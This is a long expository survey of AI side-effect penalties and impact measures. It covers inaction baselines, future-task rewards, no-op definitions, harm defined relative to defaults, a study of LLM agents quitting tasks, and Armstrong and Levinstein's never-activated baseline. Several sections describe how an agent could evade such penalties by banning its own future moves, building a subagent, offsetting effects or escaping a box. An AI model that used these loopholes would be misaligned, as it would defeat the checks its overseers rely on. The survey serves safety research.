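Krakovna's fallback for designers who can't reward the finished state is a baseline that starts as initial inaction but moves its branch point to the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. The agent is rewarded when it takes the vase off the belt, and from then on the vase stays off the belt in the baseline. On the way to the shop, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the house door stays shut in the baseline. This gives the right incentive in both cases. It also rewards the agent only once, which avoids the reason to resist being switched off. It still needs rollouts whenever the branch point moves and at the end of the episode, to catch delayed harm. It fails if the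 designers add small rewards for progress, because a reward for stepping outside would restart the baseline with the door already open.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide which effects the agent may offset. The agent would be free to offset any effect except those that the goal state causes, such as the vase remaining whole. Someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that extending the idea to tasks without a goal state is an open problem.

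### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues builds the initial inaction baseline into a reward instead of a penalty. Their starting point is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. A broken vase is a loss because nobody can put flowers in it. At each step T the agent receives, on top of its task reward,

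r_aux(s_T) = β · D(s_T) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s_T)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. Vᵢ(s_T) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to reach task i's goal from its current state. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

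This is the version whose agent took the sushi. To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which follows the default policy from the start of the episode. After the same number of steps, both agents set out for the goal of the future task, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it. In a world without chance, the value becomes

Vᵢ(s_T, s′_T) = γ^max(n, n′)

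where n′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. Suppose it needs five steps to put flowers in the vase, and γ = 0.99. If the real agent also needs five, this task is worth 0.95. If it has broken the vase, n is infinite and the task is worth nothing. If it has found a way to do the job in two steps, the task is still worth 0.95, because it has to wait for the reference agent. For the uneaten sushi, n′ is infinite, since the diner has finished the dish in the reference world. The task is worth nothing whatever the real agent does, so it gains nothing by taking the dish.

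In deterministic worlds, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. The method therefore handles the open-door case, but it also gives the agent an incentive to put the rescued vase back. Krakovna and colleagues again rely on the task reward to counter that incentive.

Besides the sushi world, they tested it on a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and can save time by jamming boxes against walls. With two boxes, an agent without the extra reward jammed both. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state also jammed both, because collecting a coin already makes returning impossible, so jamming boxes doesn't reduce its reward any further. The future-task agent jammed neither. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but an agent using a neural network to estimate the extra reward jammed an average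 of 1.04 boxes per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without it. These results support the idea of future tasks, but none of the test worlds contains an open door or anything like it, so the case for branching at the start instead of at the last step rests on the worked example.

### An agent that limits its own choices

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, has argued that an agent with a stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning its present and future preferences conflict. Such an agent will pay to restrict its later choices, and anyone who can sell it that restriction could collect the payment.

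In the argument's example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button eight squares to the east. A red button lies three squares south of the midpoint of the path. Reaching the red button earns no reward, but it is the robot's only auxiliary goal, so the robot is penalized for every change in how quickly it could get there. The red button is worth γⁿ when the robot is n steps away. Walking straight to the blue button takes the robot from seven steps away to three and back to seven. It is penalized for the change in both directions, for a total penalty of 2(γ³ − γ⁷).

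Now let the robot ban itself from moving south for the next 12 turns, at no cost in time. Its quickest way to the red button is then to stand above it, wait for the ban to end and walk three squares south, which takes 15 turns. The robot pays γ⁷ − γ¹⁵ once, for this loss of ability. After that it can walk to the blue button for free, because wherever it is on the path, it would still have to wait for the ban to run out. With γ = 0.9 and the blue button worth 2 (illustrative values), the totals are:

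| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk straight to the blue button | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Ban moving south, then walk | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

This robot was never going to move south, so the ban changes only what it *could* have done, and the penalty depends on that. People, by contrast, usually restrict themselves to resist a temptation.

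The other two baselines don't remove the problem. Both compare the real robot with one that stays seven steps from the red button, so the real robot is penalized whenever it could get there sooner. It would gain from any easily imposed restriction that kept the journey at seven turns. Armstrong therefore traced the inconsistency to deviation measures that depend on the best the agent could do, which include both relative reachability and attainable utility. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong's fullest treatment of the subject, states that an agent can evade a penalty defined by its possible future actions by restricting those actions.

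### Building a second agent

The agent can exploit this more drastically by building another agent, or subagent, to do the work. In Armstrong's example, the parts of a second robot lie next to the first. The penalty again depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button, and the baseline is stepwise without rollouts.

1. The robot assembles the second one without legs. It could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it pays nothing.
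2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then to pursue the blue button by any means. It still pays nothing.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the second robot on. If the first robot set out for the red button now, the two idle turns would keep the second one from getting in its way, so its measured ability is unchanged.
4. From then on the first robot takes only no-ops. An agent that takes a no-op is always in its own stepwise baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

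In the discussion of Armstrong's earlier post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna disputed how far this problem extends. Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses every delayed effect, so subagents are not a special case. With rollouts, the forecast made when the first robot switches on the second includes what the second will do. If that achieves any auxiliary goal, the first robot is penalized. Designers could ensure this penalty by including an auxiliary goal that is met in every state except the one before the subagent existed.

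Armstrong replied that penalizing the agent for building the subagent is not enough, because that penalty must also be larger than the penalty for doing the job in any other useful way. A subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary goals very finely, and the agent incurs no penalty after the first one. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and added a reason why the agent might gain from building a subagent. On a winding road, a no-op at any point means a crash, so stepwise rollouts repeatedly penalize the driver for turning the wheel. Handing over to a subagent replaces those penalties with a single one. In effect, this replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does.

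Whether the penalty still works when the agent can build subagents therefore depends on the inaction baseline and on the deviation measure. In another of Armstrong's layouts, the first robot starts eight steps from the red button and is penalized for being able to reach it any sooner. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot would have to take a detour of 28 turns. If it builds a second robot, that robot can take the short route in nine turns while the first stays where it started. This saves time if building the second robot takes fewer than 19 turns. The first robot must also give up control of the second, because being able to order it to turn south would increase the first robot's own ability to get the red button pressed, which would be penalized.

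A penalty on *lost* ability is harder to escape this way. Suppose the first robot has to give its own legs to an independent successor. It can no longer reach the red button, and it pays for the loss. It can avoid the charge by building a successor that obeys orders, but then somebody can still get the red button pressed, which is what the penalty was meant to preserve. Armstrong's conclusions for the main types of measure are:

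| What the measure penalises | Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |
| Losses in what the agent can do, as in relative reachability | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |
| Gains in what the agent can do | Subagent escapes | Subagent mostly escapes |
| Both gains and losses, as in attainable utility | Subagent escapes | Limit on losses holds, limit on gains mostly fails |

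The last row is awkward for attainable utility because Turner and colleagues count gains in order to stop an agent from acquiring power. The subagent may be unable to press the red button, but nothing stops it from gaining that ability. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline should behave roughly like the right-hand column once the subagent exists.

Armstrong worked out these examples by hand, with a single auxiliary goal, and did not observe them in a trained agent. For the penalty to be zero with 30 random goals, as in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, a subagent would have to leave the first agent's prospects unchanged on all 30. Armstrong replies that a capable agent has many more actions to choose from than a robot on a grid, and that it only needs to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it.

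Turner proposed closing the loophole by using the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary goal. A subagent that kept this measure constant would then hold the agent back from its own task. Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose the subagent takes N turns to build. The agent programs it to restrain the agent for one turn before pursuing the task if it is finished on time, but to start the task at once if it is finished a turn late. At every stage of construction, the agent then expects the same reward whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so the comparison with a no-op shows no difference. Turner largely accepted the point, and expected the exact way of measuring inaction to be the next part of the design that an agent could exploit.

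## What fills the place of the AI's action

Turner expected an agent to exploit the exact definition of inaction next. That definition is a design decision. In a gridworld, the programmer adds a no-op to the list of actions and decides what it does, but outside a simulator nobody has made that decision in advance. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna named this as an obstacle to using side-effect penalties in realistic settings, where doing nothing is "not so well defined". If the AI at the water plant does nothing, the pumps might stop or might keep delivering their last dose.

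### The car on the winding road

The definition of a no-op matters most when the AI is already controlling something that moves. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If a no-op leaves the controls as they are, the default outcome at any moment is a crash. If the AI then corners so sharply that a passenger's coffee spills, a penalty that counts only losses relative to that default doesn't include the spill, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. The same is true of almost any carelessness short of a crash.

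An earlier branch point helps only if the car was parked at that point. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI may take over from a human while the car is already moving, in which case the initial inaction baseline also begins with a moving car that nobody is steering.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Krakovna have debated a version of this problem that concerns other drivers. Shah asked what people mean when they say that somebody had a large effect on them. The stepwise baseline compares what each other driver does with a world in which that driver falls unconscious at the wheel. Those drivers would crash, so by this measure they all have an enormous effect on you just by continuing to drive. Krakovna answered that this is a fault of the stepwise form, and that a baseline with an earlier branch point would use a world in which the other driver never left the garage.

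Shah had two objections. The first was that a person's life has no obvious moment at which to start the inaction, whereas a training episode has a first step. Shah accepted that this matters little for an AI trained in episodes, but expected researchers to stop relying on episodes eventually. The second was that ordinary traffic would count as a constant effect on you, because if the other drivers had all stayed in their garages, the roads would be empty and you could drive at 120 miles an hour.

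Shah suggested comparing a driver's behaviour with what people expected the driver to do. By this measure, normal driving has almost no effect and falling asleep has a large one, which fits how people talk. Krakovna replied that expected behaviour is also a counterfactual, and that somebody has to extract it from people who may not know what they expected. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to put the idea into code, and had offered it only as a guide to intuition. Both left open whether any baseline could meet every reasonable demand.

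### Substitutes for the no-op

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the car's default. The table shows this and two other substitutes applied to the spilled coffee.

| Default policy | What happens in the comparison world | Does the spill count? | What designers need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | The car leaves the road | No | A definition of the no-op |
| Known safe policy, such as following the road | The coffee stays in the cup | Yes | A policy that is safe wherever the AI might take the car |
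| An older, weaker AI driver | The older driver takes the same corner | Only if the older driver corners more gently | Evidence that the older driver's habits are acceptable |
| A human takes the wheel | It depends on how ready the human is | Usually | A competent human who can take over at any moment |

**A known safe policy.** Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design the default, but warn that this can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They think side-effect penalties can't be used for continuous control, such as driving, until somebody solves this problem. A default program that can follow any road already does much of the AI's job, and the AI isn't penalized for harm the program would also cause. If the program keeps to the lane but doesn't brake for pedestrians, the AI gets no penalty for hitting one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* likewise guarantees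 a low long-run rate of bad outcomes only if its designated baseline action, which could be to do nothing or to defer, is safe enough to fall back on.

**A weaker trained policy** takes less work to use as a baseline, because the older system already exists. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly penalise a model for drifting too far from the version they started with. However, any bad behaviour carried over from the older version then counts as no change. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use a reference policy in a related way. They define a policy as "reward hacking" if it does better than the reference policy on the reward the designers wrote down, but worse on the one the designers care about. Marklund and colleagues object that the reference policy may be very good, in which case doing worse than it need not mean doing any damage.

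**Always handing over to a human.** Marklund and colleagues also describe a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can delegate any step to a human. The baseline is the performance of an agent that always delegates. In the car, this baseline assumes the human can take over at once, but a passenger who hasn't looked at the road for an hour may do little better than a no-op for the first few seconds. The human's skill may also depend on how long the AI has been doing the work, as the colonoscopy studies suggested.

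Researchers who test game-playing agents often use random actions as the zero point instead. Marklund and colleagues argue that what this zero point means depends on the environment. An agent that acts at random in the building game Minecraft would hardly change anything, so it would score about the same as an agent that does nothing. In other environments, random actions could be disastrous.

These choices reflect a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy. Krakovna, on the AXRP podcast, describes it as what happens by default, which need not be safe. Krakovna's version is enough if the aim is only to identify what the AI caused. For example, if an idle AI fails to prevent a collision between two human drivers, the collision isn't its side effect. But a penalty also pulls the agent's behaviour towards the baseline, and a large enough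 penalty makes the agent follow the baseline exactly. An AI that is already driving therefore needs a default that is safe to follow.

### Why an agent may freeze

In the chaotic environments that Lindner and colleagues warned about, even a harmless no-op may leave no right value for β, the weight of the penalty for deviating from the no-op outcome. In an invented example, an agent can do a job safely for 10 points, take a harmful shortcut for 11, or do nothing for 0.

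| | Deviation if done safely | Deviation with the shortcut | Weights β that make the agent work safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm environment | 1 | 50 | Between about 0.02 and 10 |
| Chaotic environment | 100 | 105 | None |

In the chaotic environment, the shortcut's harm adds only 5 units to a deviation that is already 100. The agent takes the shortcut if β is below about 0.105 and does nothing if β is higher.

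This undermines the obvious way to choose β. In AXRP, Krakovna suggests starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. The hope is to reach careful behaviour before careless behaviour, which requires a broad range of weights that work. Krakovna recalled finding such a range in the box world, but said it was unclear whether more complex environments have one.

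Lindner and colleagues add that the problem depends on which actions have effects that grow. If only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, a penalty can suppress them without interfering much with ordinary work. But if the effects of simply moving grow, the agent can't work at all. The problem also gets worse as agents get better at prediction. An agent with a precise model of physics can foresee far more of the disturbances its movements will set off, and it is penalized for all of them. Designers could avoid this by giving the agent a cruder model, but then it would also be worse at foreseeing the side effects that matter.

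A common suggestion is to describe the world more coarsely, for example by average temperatures instead of the positions of air molecules. But Lindner and colleagues argue that chaos can affect coarse features too, such as the weather on a particular day. They add that an advanced agent may need to develop finer features of its own, which its designers would not control.

Using coarser features also doesn't settle which effects people mind. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, contrasted a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather a year later with someone deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city. Both change the weather a great deal, but only steering the hurricane seems to be the kind of side effect a penalty should prevent. Krakovna said that an agent can use butterfly effects to get what it wants if the penalty ignores them, but that counting them creates other odd incentives.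 Her tentative view was that agents should avoid even beneficial butterfly effects, because people could not follow what the agent was doing. For instance, an agent might serve someone apricots when they wanted biscuits because it had worked out that this would change their vote.

*SafeLife 1.0* builds the distributions it compares by sampling from 1,000 successive states after a run with the agent and from another 1,000 after a run without it. Patterns on these boards either settle down or keep changing on much shorter timescales, so 1,000 states are enough to show what is typical. A region that changes constantly looks similar in both samples, even if no two moments match. The method takes a lot of computation, and *SafeLife 1.0* recommends it mainly for the end of an episode. It also requires the sample to cover the world's full range of behaviour, which may never happen for a town or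 a market.

### Harm relative to a default

A default can also decide whether an action counts as harm at all, as it did for the doctor and the bystander who each gave no treatment. Richens and colleagues start from a standard account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, written ā. Roughly, the harm done by action a is

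h = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

U(a) is how well off the person is after the action, and U(ā) is how well off they would have been under the default. E is an average over what might have happened under the default, given what is known about what did happen. The maximum means only losses count. A harm-averse agent maximises U − λh, where λ is the weight given to harm.

In the main example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The default is to leave the investment as it is.

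An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An agent with ordinary risk aversion, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never makes the clever trade, however risk-averse it is. It penalises the market's swings as if it had caused them, so it prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. The trade does no harm by the definition above, since it leaves Alice $10 better off than the default whatever the market does. A harm-averse agent chooses the trade once λ passes about 12.

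If cancelling is the default instead, the trade exposes Alice to losses that she would have avoided, and its expected harm rises from zero to about $27. With λ = 15, an agent that made the trade under the first default now cancels the investment, even though Alice's money, the market and the agent's aversion to harm are unchanged.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition of harm in 2022. It replaces the default action with a default utility, which is a level of well-being. An action harms a person if it leaves them below that level and choosing it over some alternative caused the worse outcome. Suppose the assistant can only cancel Alice's investment or leave it alone. In the first column below, it cancels an investment that would have returned $150, and in the second, it leaves alone one that returns only $30.

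| Standard of comparison | The AI cancels: $80 instead of $150 | The AI does nothing: $30 instead of $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Default action: leave the investment alone | Harm of $70 | No harm |
| Default action: cancel the investment | No harm | Harm of $50 |
| Default utility: $80 | No harm | Harm |
| Default utility: $100 | Harm | Harm |

If doing nothing is the default action, it can never count as harmful, because the formula compares it with itself. With a default utility, doing nothing can count as harmful, but not every missed benefit does. Somebody who decides not to give you a present hasn't harmed you, provided your utility is no lower than the default. But this approach misses losses that don't take a person below the default. If the assistant's choice left Alice with $90 instead of $500, a default utility of $80 would register no harm.

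Neither definition says which default is right. For Alice, the answer presumably depends on what she asked the assistant to do.

### Quitting and refusing

For an agent built on a language model, the closest thing to a no-op is to stop working on the task. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this as a safety measure on 12 language models. They used 144 scenarios in which an agent has tools such as a bank account, a smart lock or a patient database, all simulated by another language model. The users mean no harm, but their instructions leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, an agent sent the money to the first.

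One alternative prompt told the agents that they could quit. A stronger one told them that they must quit if no available action was clearly safe, or if they needed more information to act safely. With the stronger prompt, an agent in the Bitcoin case stopped and asked the user which address to use. A language model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. These are some of the changes from the standard prompt to the stronger one:

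| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average change, all 12 models | +0.40 | −0.03 | 25% |

The weaker prompt raised safety by only 0.17 on average. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that only explicit instructions overcome. But some of the smaller changes may not be caused by quitting, because Llama 3.3 70B's safety score rose by 0.10 under the weaker prompt even though it never quit.

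The larger gains are harder to dismiss, but they depend on treating inaction as safe. The safety score depends only on the tool calls an agent makes, so an agent that quits before using any tools gets full marks, whatever happens to the user as a result. This seems fair in the Bitcoin case, because the money stays where it is and the user can answer the question. But the simulated tools also include an emergency dispatch system. If an agent there stopped before sending an ambulance, the safety score would not reflect the delay. Only the helpfulness score could, and for most of the models that was already around 1 out of 3 or lower before they had the option to quit. The experiment is good evidence that these agents can be made to stop before taking risky actions, but much weaker evidence that stopping is safe.

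Anthropic distinguishes these two questions in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon. These restrict the model's own actions and don't require it to prevent other people's actions, so the model can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing, which Anthropic calls the null action. Beyond that list, Anthropic doesn't regard refusal as automatically safe, and it counts failing to help as a real downside.

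Richens and colleagues define harm relative to an explicit default action. Suppose a model refuses to answer a reasonable medical question, and the person who asked it comes to harm that a good answer would have prevented. The refusal did harm if the default is to give an ordinary helpful answer, but not if the default is to refuse.

### Inaction as the threshold for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues use inaction to judge how badly an AI has performed. Their baseline value, V^∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on without it. Any performance below this is detrimental. Even a robot that only knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, so they need a second reference point to measure how bad the shortfall is. This is the orthogonal value, V^⊥, which is the expected return from a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world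 whose contents are arranged at random.

An agent's performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅

At η = 0, performance only has to be no better than the baseline value, while at η = 1, the baseline's entire advantage over a world unrelated to human wishes is lost. Marklund and colleagues chose this scale over one that runs down to the worst possible outcome because the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it would destroy what people value as a by-product, rather than deliberately do the opposite of what they want.

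One worked example uses a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The state of the world is a position on the grid, and people want it to be near one square and far from another. They have already brought it fairly close to the good square. If nobody deploys the agent, they keep moving it closer, with an 80% chance of a step in the right direction each time, until it arrives. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the position people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they have yet to make. The orthogonal value is 0.

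In this world, only the agent's actions change the state once it is deployed, and one of those actions is to stay put. An agent that always stayed put would keep the 4.1 and lose the 3.7, giving it η ≈ 0.47, almost halfway to a complete catastrophe, even though it had damaged nothing. It would score so badly because human progress stops when the agent is deployed, which is an artificial feature of the grid. In the paper's other example, set in Minecraft, the human keeps building alongside the agent, so an idle agent should lose little or nothing.

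## The world in which the AI was never switched on

Marklund and colleagues judge an agent against a world in which nobody deploys it. Armstrong and Levinstein had built a side-effect penalty on a similar baseline in 2015 and specified a physical event that would produce the baseline world.

Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R measures impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty, as β did earlier. They cap u at a level the AI can approach without much difficulty, so that extra success at the task can't pay for a large impact.

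The signal that starts the AI runs along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it's blocked and the AI stays off. Impact is the difference between the futures the AI expects given X and given ¬X. The designers can make ¬X as unlikely as they want, because probabilities conditional on ¬X don't depend on how likely ¬X was.

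In an earlier version, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), Armstrong justified such a device by arguing that asking a working AI to imagine that nobody had turned it on would likely cause problems. The AI has overwhelming evidence that somebody did, and the instruction doesn't specify what happened differently. A blocked signal is a specific event with specific consequences. It also puts the branch point very late, after the owners have built the AI and pressed the button, so the baseline is a world with a finished AI that failed to start, not one in which nobody built it.

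### Comparing worlds coarsely

A complete description of a world either includes the running AI or doesn't. So each such world has a probability of zero, or very close to it, either if the AI was switched on (X) or if it wasn't (¬X), as Armstrong noted in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). If R compared worlds in this much detail, every AI would score the maximum difference, however little it did.

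The remedy is coarse-graining, which means treating worlds as the same if they match on a chosen list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. If V_w is the list of values these variables take in world w, then

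R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|, taken over all worlds w

Suppose the only variable is whether a county's electricity use will be normal or high. With the AI off, the chance of high use is 10%. With the AI on and working modestly, it is 11%, so R = 0.01. If the AI planned to fill the county with computers, the chance might be 70%, so R = 0.6. With u capped at 1 and μ = 10, the penalty is 0.1 for the modest plan and 6 for the expansion.

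The list of variables can't include the AI's own electricity use, because that directly reveals whether the AI is on. The AI only needs to estimate the variables, so nobody has to measure them. The aim is to catch the AI before it makes sweeping changes, because an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to whatever value the baseline required.

Taking the maximum can miss a large change that is spread over many outcomes. If the future given X is spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of values, and the future given ¬X over 1,000 entirely different ones, R is only 0.001 even though the two futures have nothing in common. The maximum does detect an AI that forces the world into one combination, which is the case Armstrong and Levinstein fear most, and they allow for softer versions of the formula. Armstrong's 2012 proposal added up the differences, which would detect both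 cases.

Designers also have to choose the variables. *Low impact agency* repeats an argument against choosing them by physical size. An AI might notice that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The variables therefore have to reflect what people care about, which the penalty was supposed to spare designers from specifying.

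Another objection to the 2012 proposal, from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that an AI with such a penalty might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. One reply was that the AI can always do nothing, and because u is capped, any plan with a large penalty, including this one, scores worse than doing nothing. Another was that R compares the AI's expectations under X and ¬X. If the AI knows that running will move a hurricane but has no idea where, it gives each city the same chance of a hurricane in both cases, so the difference is zero.

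The second reply depends on the AI's ignorance. In an example from the same discussion, an AI's answer to a question makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out, escapes, and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. This is offsetting, which can occur under both the never-activated baseline and the initial inaction baseline.

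### Idle and absent

*Low impact agency* treats an AI that has never been on and an AI that only outputs an empty string as two versions of the same baseline. They differ in what people see. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere fact that an AI had done something might be reported and discussed until it affected economic policy, philosophy and the development of AI. Every useful action would then have a large impact, and no value of μ, the weight on the impact penalty, would make the AI work safely.

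The proposed precaution is a sealed box that keeps people from seeing whether the AI is active. Boxes in other safety proposals keep an AI from acting on the world. With this box in place, any remaining difference between X and ¬X comes from the AI's decisions and not from its presence.

A useful message would still reveal that the AI was switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest putting a substitute, such as a chatbot or a program that picks messages at random, in the box to answer if the AI stays off. The substitute gives the baseline a default policy, so the AI's safest course is to imitate the substitute perfectly. To get better work from the AI, the designers exempt one result from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, the substitute picks one at random, and the owners announce a year later whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The AI compares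 the world where it was switched on and the pick succeeded with the world where it stayed off and the pick succeeded. The substitute succeeds one time in 1,000, so its success would be lucky but not strange. The owners' new wealth appears in both worlds and adds nothing to the penalty, but an escape from the box would still be penalized.

### What people do when the AI fails to start

People outside the box would eventually discover that the AI had failed to start, and Armstrong and Levinstein expected the engineers to try again. Armstrong's 2015 post *Humans get different counterfactuals* describes two reactions that would spoil the baseline. People might conclude from such an improbable failure that their whole understanding of the world is wrong, and behave erratically. Or they might feel embarrassed and switch the AI on anyway.

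Armstrong's solution is to add an earlier stage that fails more often. The signal first passes a point that lets it through 99% of the time, and then the original one, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, so they put the failure down to the first, with probability

P(first stage | signal blocked) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, the chance that the second stage was responsible for the failure is about one in 10,000. The AI still defines its baseline by the second stage, but the people in that baseline behave as if the ordinary 1% failure had happened. They would have planned for a 1% chance of failure, and could have committed in advance not to try again immediately.

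This replaces an unpredictable reaction with a planned one, but the baseline still contains a reaction, and how calm it is depends on how firmly the owners are committed to the plan. In the discussion of *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, Turner calls it unlikely that people would simply forget about advanced AI. They would more plausibly decide that the design didn't work and try a variant. If the variant used the same kind of penalty, that penalty would depend on what would happen if the variant did nothing and people adjusted and restarted it, and Turner could not say where this chain would end.

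### When a replacement would do the same damage

The second attempt can hide harm. Suppose the first AI plans to do something disastrous, and expects that if its signal fails, the engineers will start a similar AI that does the same. The disaster then happens under both X and ¬X, so R is close to zero. Waiting three months before the second attempt might not help, since both AIs could set up the damage to happen on the same later date.

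*Low impact*, an article by Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the same problem with two AIs that share a task, where either will take over if the other fails. Each calculates that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so it counts itself as having almost no impact, although together they change a great deal. Yudkowsky credits the observation to Armstrong. An AI might create this situation by building its own backup in one round of work, so that neither measures an impact from itself in the next round.

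For the human attempts to restart the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein point to a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, which replaces the AI's task reward u with

u′ = u − E(u | ¬X)

The AI subtracts whatever it would expect to gain if it had never been switched on. In Armstrong's example, one AI values paperclips and another values staples, and each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. They have no contact but reason identically, so each expects the other to choose as it does, and both make ten for the other. The subtraction cancels this gain, because the first AI would have received its ten paperclips even if it had never been switched on, and the same is true of the second AI's staples, so each makes one of its own item instead.

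Armstrong and Levinstein don't work out how to adapt this to a replacement AI. The subtraction would presumably remove the reward for a disaster that the replacement would have caused too. But it would also remove the reward for ordinary work that the replacement would have done just as well.

Several AIs can also do harm together when each has a small effect but the effects add up to a large one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch, and warn that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may be before the design is safe.

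### What a blocked signal is evidence of

Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, though they mention that a causal counterfactual might better measure the effects of X. The choice makes no difference if the noise in the wire is independent of everything else, but it matters a great deal if something else can also block the signal.

Suppose the gas has a one in 1,000,000 chance of blocking the signal, and a regional power failure, which would also block it, has a one in 100,000 chance of happening (invented figures). Given ¬X, there is then a 91% chance of a power failure. The conditional baseline is therefore a region that has probably lost power, and the AI could reduce its penalty by cutting the power. A causal counterfactual blocks the signal without changing anything that might have blocked it, so the power stays on in that baseline.

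Causal counterfactuals have their own problems, which Armstrong describes in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*. In his example, a witness tells a jury that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge instructs the jury to assume that he didn't. A juror who obeys but still accepts everything else they saw and heard must explain why the witness and judge said what they did. The best explanation may be a conspiracy to frame the accused, which would suggest he is innocent, so the juror acquits. Causal and conditional reasoning both lead to this result. An AI that assumed it was never switched on (¬X) but kept its memories of running would need equally odd explanations. Armstrong and Levinstein use a prior distribution, the probabilities from before those observations, which should avoid this problem.

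### Two AIs and an asteroid

Measuring impact against the never-activated baseline penalises good effects as heavily as bad ones. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and an AI could aim a laser to deflect it. In the baseline world the asteroid hits, so saving the planet would count as an enormous impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein divide the job of aiming the laser between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice must output the correct x-coordinate and Bob the correct y-coordinate. Alice's objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever she does, so giving the right x-coordinate has little impact. Bob's objective likewise counts only worlds in which Alice is off. Both are in fact on, so the laser receives both correct coordinates and hits its target.

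Alice doesn't need a false belief for this. *Utility vs Probability* shows that changing how much an AI cares about an event can have the same effect on its choices as changing the probability it gives to the event. In the table, which uses invented numbers, Alice is 99% sure that Bob is on, a correct coordinate is worth 1 point, and deflecting the asteroid loses her 1,000 points.

| Alice's output | Value if Bob is off | Value if Bob is on | Expected value | Expected value if she ignores worlds with Bob on |
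|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct x-coordinate | 1 | −999 | −989 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One commenter asked why this should be safer than a false belief if the behaviour is identical in every case. Armstrong admitted that it mostly felt safer, because the proposals for false beliefs had all seemed to fail.

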